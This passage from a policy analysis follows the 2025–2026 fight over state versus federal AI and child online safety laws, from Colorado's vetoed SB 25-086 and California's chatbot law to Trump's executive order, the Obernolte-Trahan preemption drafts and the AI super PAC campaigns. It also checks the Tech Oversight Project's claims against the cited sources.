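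They could also divide over federal law. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could accept a strong federal law on frontier models that overrode state ones. A group that also wants states to regulate social media and chatbots would give up more in such a deal if the federal law displaced many other state laws.

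### The Colorado bill and the accusation against Meta

Colorado's SB 25-086, which dealt with harm to individual children, would have given large social media companies 72 hours to comply with search warrants in cases involving drug sales, gun sales or the sexual exploitation of minors. If a user reported an account for such activity, the company would have had ten days to investigate and, if the complaint was valid, another 24 hours to remove the account. The bill would also have required a staffed hotline for police and annual reports on minors' use of the platform, according to CPR News (2025).

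The bill passed the Senate by 29 to 6 and the House by 46 to 18. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, 2025, and the Senate voted to override him the next day. The House needed 44 votes to override, but on April 28 it voted 51 to 13 to postpone the override vote until after the session ended, which killed the bill, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

Supporters of the bill blamed Rocky Mountain Gun Owners, a gun-rights group that had bombarded legislators and Republican voters with messages over the weekend. The Guardian's *They hoped their children’s deaths would bring change* (2025) reported that the group had been short of money for years and that Senator Lindsey Daugherty, one of the bill's sponsors, believed it could not have afforded the campaign without a large infusion of cash. The article did not identify a source for any such money or accuse Meta of supplying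 it, and it quoted no response from Meta.

The Tech Oversight Project made the accusation the next day, June 10, in *Did Meta Give Cash to a Colorado Right-Wing Gun-Rights Group* (2025). It phrased the headline as a question and wrote that "Coloradans believe" Meta and Big Tech were behind the money. Haworth then stated as fact that "Meta pours cash into a zombie front group". The Tech Oversight Project offered no record of a payment and no witness to one.

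Meta's lobbyists registered on January 30 as seeking amendments to the bill, while Google and TikTok moved from seeking amendments to opposing it in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Protections for Users of Social Media* (2025). Daugherty said that Meta, Google and the gun group all lobbied against the bill over the final weekend, Klamann and Coltrain reported in *Colorado lawmakers drop effort to override Gov. Polis' veto*.

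But the gun group had already registered its opposition on March 1, eight weeks before the House vote. Haworth's organization called the group "defunct", though the group had campaigned against an assault weapons ban earlier that year. The group also had its own reason to oppose the bill, which covered online gun sales. Rally for Our Rights, another gun-rights organization, made the same complaint about censorship in *SB25-086* (2025). Meta had a motive to help, and someone may have paid for the late campaign. That justified asking the question in the headline but was not enough to support Haworth's answer.

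The group's account also left out the governor's veto. Polis's office had opposed the bill from its first hearing and called at least one Republican opponent to make sure he would not switch. The ACLU of Colorado and the progressive group Working Families Power also opposed the bill. Representative Andy Boesenecker, a sponsor, attributed much of the lost support to Republicans amid the gun group's opposition, so the campaign probably mattered whoever paid for it. But the House majority leader had doubted even before that weekend that the override had enough votes.

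### Free speech, privacy and cost

Polis objected that the bill would make platforms "judge and jury" over whether their users had broken the law. The ACLU of Colorado opposed it on free-speech grounds. The Chamber of Progress said it would disproportionately affect people of color and LGBTQ youth, who use social media to find communities.

Attorney General Phil Weiser wrote an advisory opinion defending the bill's constitutionality. He later told Denver7 (2025) that the First Amendment "doesn't give companies the right to hurt kids". A harder question is whether a platform working to a deadline would also remove lawful posts about guns or drugs as a precaution. The Tech Oversight Project's statement on the bill did not address this question.

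No court ruled on SB 86, but judges have blocked other child-safety laws. In late 2023, a federal judge in a case brought by NetChoice stopped California's age-appropriate design code from taking effect, citing potential First Amendment violations. In November 2025, another federal judge blocked a Colorado law whose requirements included that platforms warn minors about health effects after long or late-night use, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers revisit social media guardrails for youth as global momentum grows* (2026).

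Age checks raise a separate privacy problem, because companies must identify minors in order to treat them differently. Polis's office told legislators that determining a user's age with certainty is often impossible, and that gathering the data for the annual reports could violate the state's own privacy law. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice said that publishing what children view most would show predators where to find them. Supporters had a strong case for another part of the bill, the deadline for responding to warrants. One mother, Chelsea Congdon, told CPR News that Snapchat never responded when the sheriff's office asked about the account used to sell her son fentanyl-laced pills. Legislators could have met the privacy objection and still helped police by dropping the reports and keeping the deadline.

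The dispute over compliance costs is clearest in California's SB 243, a law with no outside sponsor that covers companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to take further steps for users they know are minors. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report on it to the state each year. People injured by a violation can sue, which the RAISE Act does not allow.

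An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed that version. The bill became law on October 13, 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring had warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might try to apply the bill's definition to any chatbot with humanlike features. The right to sue makes that risk expensive, but it also keeps enforcement from depending on a state agency's budget.

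Colorado passed its own chatbot law, HB26-1263, in 2026. Operators must take steps to determine users' ages, adopt protocols against self-harm and use "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors. Parents from Blue Rising, an organization that had fought for SB 86, think such wording leaves too much to the companies' discretion. In October they asked legislators to strengthen the law, according to Wilson's *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (2026).

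## The return of preemption and the campaign against AI super PACs, November 2025 to December 2026

Supporters of preemption tried again less than five months after the 99-1 vote. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so lawmakers attach provisions to it that would be hard to pass alone.

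Two days later, in the Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), Haworth called the plan a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for tech companies. She said nothing had fundamentally changed since the Senate vote except that "more people have been scammed and more kids are dead".

The Punchbowl story, which the group reprinted below her statement, suggests that the debate over preemption had shifted. Moderate Democrats and members of the California delegation had told Punchbowl that they wanted a federal AI law that overrode state ones, as long as Congress wrote the federal standard first. Some supporters of preemption were also willing to leave more state laws in place. A deal between these two groups would be harder to attack than the moratorium, which had offered no federal standard.

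House Republicans were also considering a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. On December 1 the Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the bill "toxic and toothless" and accused them of using it to win a permanent ban on state AI laws. The group supported the version the Senate had passed.

The Institute for Family Studies, which had also polled on the moratorium, worked with YouGov to ask voters about adding a ban on state AI regulation to a military spending bill. Fifty-seven percent opposed the ban and 19 percent supported it. Congress left preemption out of the bill despite heavy pressure from Trump and the industry, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*.

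### Trump's executive order

The White House was already working on an order against state AI laws, and a draft leaked in November. In a Tech Oversight Project statement (2025), Haworth said the order would create a "taxpayer-funded death panel" to decide "whether kids live or die". This misdescribed the process, because federal officials could choose which state laws to challenge, but a judge would decide whether each law survived. She also said the state protections at risk had no federal equivalent, although federal prosecutors can already bring cases over AI-made child abuse images.

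Trump signed the order on December 11. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that conflicted with the order and, within 90 days, set conditions for states to receive the remaining BEAD broadband money. The White House was to draft a bill that would replace state rules with a national framework.

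That last instruction reflects the limits of an executive order, since broad preemption requires an act of Congress. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal or suspend a state law. The task force therefore has to challenge laws one at a time and persuade a court that each is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

By late June 2026, only the Justice Department had met its deadline under the order, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Andy Jung, 2026). The Commerce Department had published neither its review of state laws nor its broadband conditions. The Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard until the Commerce Department's review appeared, and the Federal Trade Commission had missed its deadline for a policy statement.

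The Justice Department did help stop one important law, the Colorado AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic bias. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on April 9. The department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. Colorado's legislators then replaced the act with a narrower, more business-friendly law.

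The day after Trump signed the order, Haworth predicted that it would "almost certainly backfire" because Democratic states would keep passing AI laws while Republican states fell behind (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The prediction about Democratic states was partly right. Illinois passed a law in May 2026 requiring audits of frontier developers, but Colorado, which also has a Democratic governor, retreated. The prediction about Republican states depended largely on their fear of losing broadband money, and six months later the Commerce Department had still not issued the conditions for receiving it.

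### The Great American AI Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law overriding state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, had been looking for a Democratic partner for months. He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had opposed the moratorium. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April, had persuaded her that Congress needed to act.

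The Tech Oversight Project tried to stop the deal before any text existed. On May 21 it led more than 40 organizations in a letter asking Trahan to abandon the talks and publicly promise to oppose any federal AI bill that preempted state law. The signers included the American Federation of Teachers, many child safety groups and the Future of Life Institute. They offered to help Trahan write a "federal baseline" that left states free to go further (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

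Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page discussion draft on June 4. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Development covered what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft would have left in place laws of general application and laws on "post-deployment activities" such as offering or using an AI system.

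In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would have examined these developers twice a year. Tech Policy Press (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day.

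### "For nothing in return"

Haworth attacked the draft the day it appeared, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quoted her.

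The draft as a whole offered more than "nothing." In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. California's SB 53 lets a company comply by publishing a thin document, and Bullock thinks xAI has done so. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly let any agency write detailed rules. Auditors therefore have an incentive to compete by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could have set conflict-of-interest rules and revoked an auditor's license.

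Haworth also argued that the bill would require less oversight than the California and New York laws, according to Gizmodo. For catastrophic risk, Bullock's comparison suggests that it would require more. The industry also treated the federal duties as meaningful. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

Still, the draft did not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an auditor found. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who revealed a serious but legal danger would have had no new protection. Bullock also doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the new rules a priority.

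Haworth's charge is much stronger for the laws she named. The draft included frontier safety rules but no child safety provisions, so a state that lost a child safety law would have had no federal law to replace it. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law that forbid developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would probably also have overridden Colorado's new AI law and a California law on disclosing training data.

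State chatbot laws were harder to classify. Many regulate the company that operates a chatbot, which seems to be regulation after deployment. But if an operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court could decide that the law regulates development. Bullock cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to regulate. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Her claim was too confident, because nobody could be sure which chatbot laws would survive.

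The Tech Oversight Project made the preemption sound broader than it was. Its *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) said the bill would block any state law that "relates to" the development of a model. The draft's phrase was "specifically regulating", and Bullock explains that courts read "relating to" much more broadly. The announcement also omitted the three-year limit. Three years could still matter a great deal, because states would have been unable to respond to new dangers from model development in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

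Bullock agreed with Haworth that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but wanted to fix it. His main proposal was to override state laws only on the subjects the federal rules covered, which were transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. He expected most AI safety groups would then support the bill or stay neutral, and thought child safety advocates might do the same.

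Bullock also warned against rejecting the whole approach. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Without a law, he argued, officials would keep making such decisions case by case, with little legal process. The Tech Oversight Project instead wanted Congress to "raise the floor" and let states go further, as it wrote in its newsletter, *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record*. That would also have met Bullock's concern, but it gave Republicans little reason to agree, since they wanted preemption from the deal.

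The draft drew broad opposition. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the bill a "hard no". Massachusetts advocacy groups wrote to Trahan on June 17 (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The next day more than 130 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, in a letter that Demand Progress organized (Demand Progress, 2026).

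### Polls in the sponsors' districts

The group had commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey the two sponsors' districts in May. It reported that 56 percent of voters in Obernolte's California district and 63 percent in Trahan's Massachusetts district opposed their representative's efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic AI risk. The survey sampled 866 likely primary voters in the California district (margin of error 3.3 points) and 637 likely voters in the Massachusetts district (3.9 points).

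In the poll reported in *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), Public Policy Polling told respondents that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" state laws protecting people from dangers including "massive loss to human life" and biological weapons. It then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. Sixteen percent chose to weaken them, 56 percent chose to keep them, and 29 percent were unsure.

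The poll measured opposition to a hostile description of the bill. None of the questions mentioned the audits or reporting duties that would replace the state laws, and the pollsters finished three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, so respondents could not have known its terms. The Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), which announced the Massachusetts results, paraphrases the questions without quoting them. One question was about Trahan supporting policies favored by the tech executives who were funding "President Trump's ballroom and campaign", which was unlikely to produce a neutral answer in a Democrat's district.

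A campaigner's poll can still show whether an attack would work. In a California sample that had favored Trump over Kamala Harris by 55 percent to 39, 43 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails", and 53 percent said the same about a vote to weaken chatbot protections for children. The results were a warning to Obernolte that an opponent could use the issue against him, but they do not show how many people would change their vote after hearing his defense, or how many would remember the issue in November.

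The 2025 national YouGov poll is better evidence that preemption was unpopular, because its question did not describe the threatened laws as lifesaving. But the question was about blocking state regulation without a federal replacement, so the poll cannot show what voters thought of the Obernolte-Trahan compromise.

### The campaign against Leading the Future

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the industry's backers formed a super PAC called Leading the Future. Its supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and it pledged to spend at least $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, Common Dreams reported. The Tech Oversight Project responded by using its usual press tactics against the funders of the push for preemption.

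On April 15, 2026, the group published an analysis of Leading the Future's latest federal filings. The super PAC had advertised $15 million in new fundraising, and the group found that all of it came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC had also moved $5 million to each of two subsidiaries, Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to a newly discovered one in Florida. It paid consultants through Prusik Partners, which kept their names out of the filings (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

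This work was useful because a voter who sees an advertisement from American Mission can't easily connect it to two investors, and the group used the filings to do so. The group was also careful to say that the $15 million might have been part of an earlier pledge. The May letter to Trahan was less careful, saying that Leading the Future was spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the midterms. All AI-focused super PACs together had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by the summer, according to an OpenSecrets count reported by KERA News (2026). That count leaves out state races but is still far below the letter's figure.

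On the day of the filings analysis, the group and 13 other organizations wrote a letter urging Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. They named Representatives Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The letter said the super PAC was "undermining Democrats" and promoting an agenda that left the public to pay AI's rising costs.

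The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* made a more specific argument. Leading the Future had presented itself as bipartisan, but White House aides had warned its donors against crossing Trump. Since then, according to the group, the super PAC had attacked Democrats and deferred to Republicans. The newsletter's main example was a special election in Georgia, where the super PAC spent more than $686,000 in the final days. One race is weak evidence of a national pattern, and the endorsements of five Democrats show that the super PAC did not oppose the whole party. One of the five, Subramanyam, supported the Obernolte-Trahan draft seven weeks after the letter.

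The group also built *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library of the industry's political advertisements. By June 5, the library covered ten organizations, including 501(c)(4) nonprofits, and described each one's position on AI regulation. The group acknowledges it cannot catch every digital advertisement and asks readers to send in those it missed.

Paid posts by influencers are especially easy to miss. In WIRED, Taylor Lorenz reported that a marketing agency was offering creators deals like $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting the views of Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. The campaign sought out left-leaning creators who covered family and lifestyle. Two of them labeled their posts as advertisements without saying who had paid.

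Haworth said that running such advertisements without disclosing the source showed "disdain for everyday people". The criticism was fair, since viewers could not tell that the advertisements were part of a political campaign. But the headline of the Tech Oversight Project's response, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), attributed the money to OpenAI and Palantir, although the group's newsletter had described the donors as executives at those companies. An executive's personal donation is not a company donation, even if the two share an interest. The group also keeps its own donors' names private.

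Leading the Future argues that AI companies need one set of national rules. That position has support well beyond the super PAC's donors, including among the Democrats who told Punchbowl they wanted a federal standard. Build American AI also invokes the rivalry with China. One of its sample scripts warned that if China won the AI race, it could obtain Americans' personal data and take their jobs. The scripts do not explain how state laws would make the United States lose its lead. Trump offered an explanation when he signed the executive order, saying companies could not succeed if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". But the frontier laws in California and New York do not require companies to obtain approval before releasing a model.

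### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still have enforced laws protecting minors, laws on how people and companies use AI, and generally applicable laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These limits were close to the fix Bullock had proposed, and they removed most of the basis for Haworth's charge about child safety and civil rights.

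The bill would also have given the commerce secretary a new power to restrict a model's development or use for up to 90 days if the secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could have renewed the order after a fresh finding. Developers that disobeyed could have faced fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Auditors would have continuously assessed the largest developers' safety measures.

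The remaining dispute was over frontier safety. Trahan's office named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the preemption clause targeted, and the Tech Oversight Project had backed both. The office's summary gives no end date for the preemption, which in the June version would have lapsed after three years. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", but Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The Tech Oversight Project appears to have made no public statement on the July bill.

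Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. It would have overridden some state laws, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In June, Haworth had named Anthropic among the companies that would gain power from federal preemption, even though Omidyar, one of her group's funders, had invested in Anthropic.

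Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's losses are therefore weak evidence that voters punished candidates for accepting its money.

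By December 4 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The new version matched the Tech Oversight Project coalition's May request to her on preemption. Two rival proposals, one from Senator Adam Schiff and the other a draft called the SAFE AI Act, also left stronger state laws alone. None of the three had become law, and any bill the new Congress passes in 2027 will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
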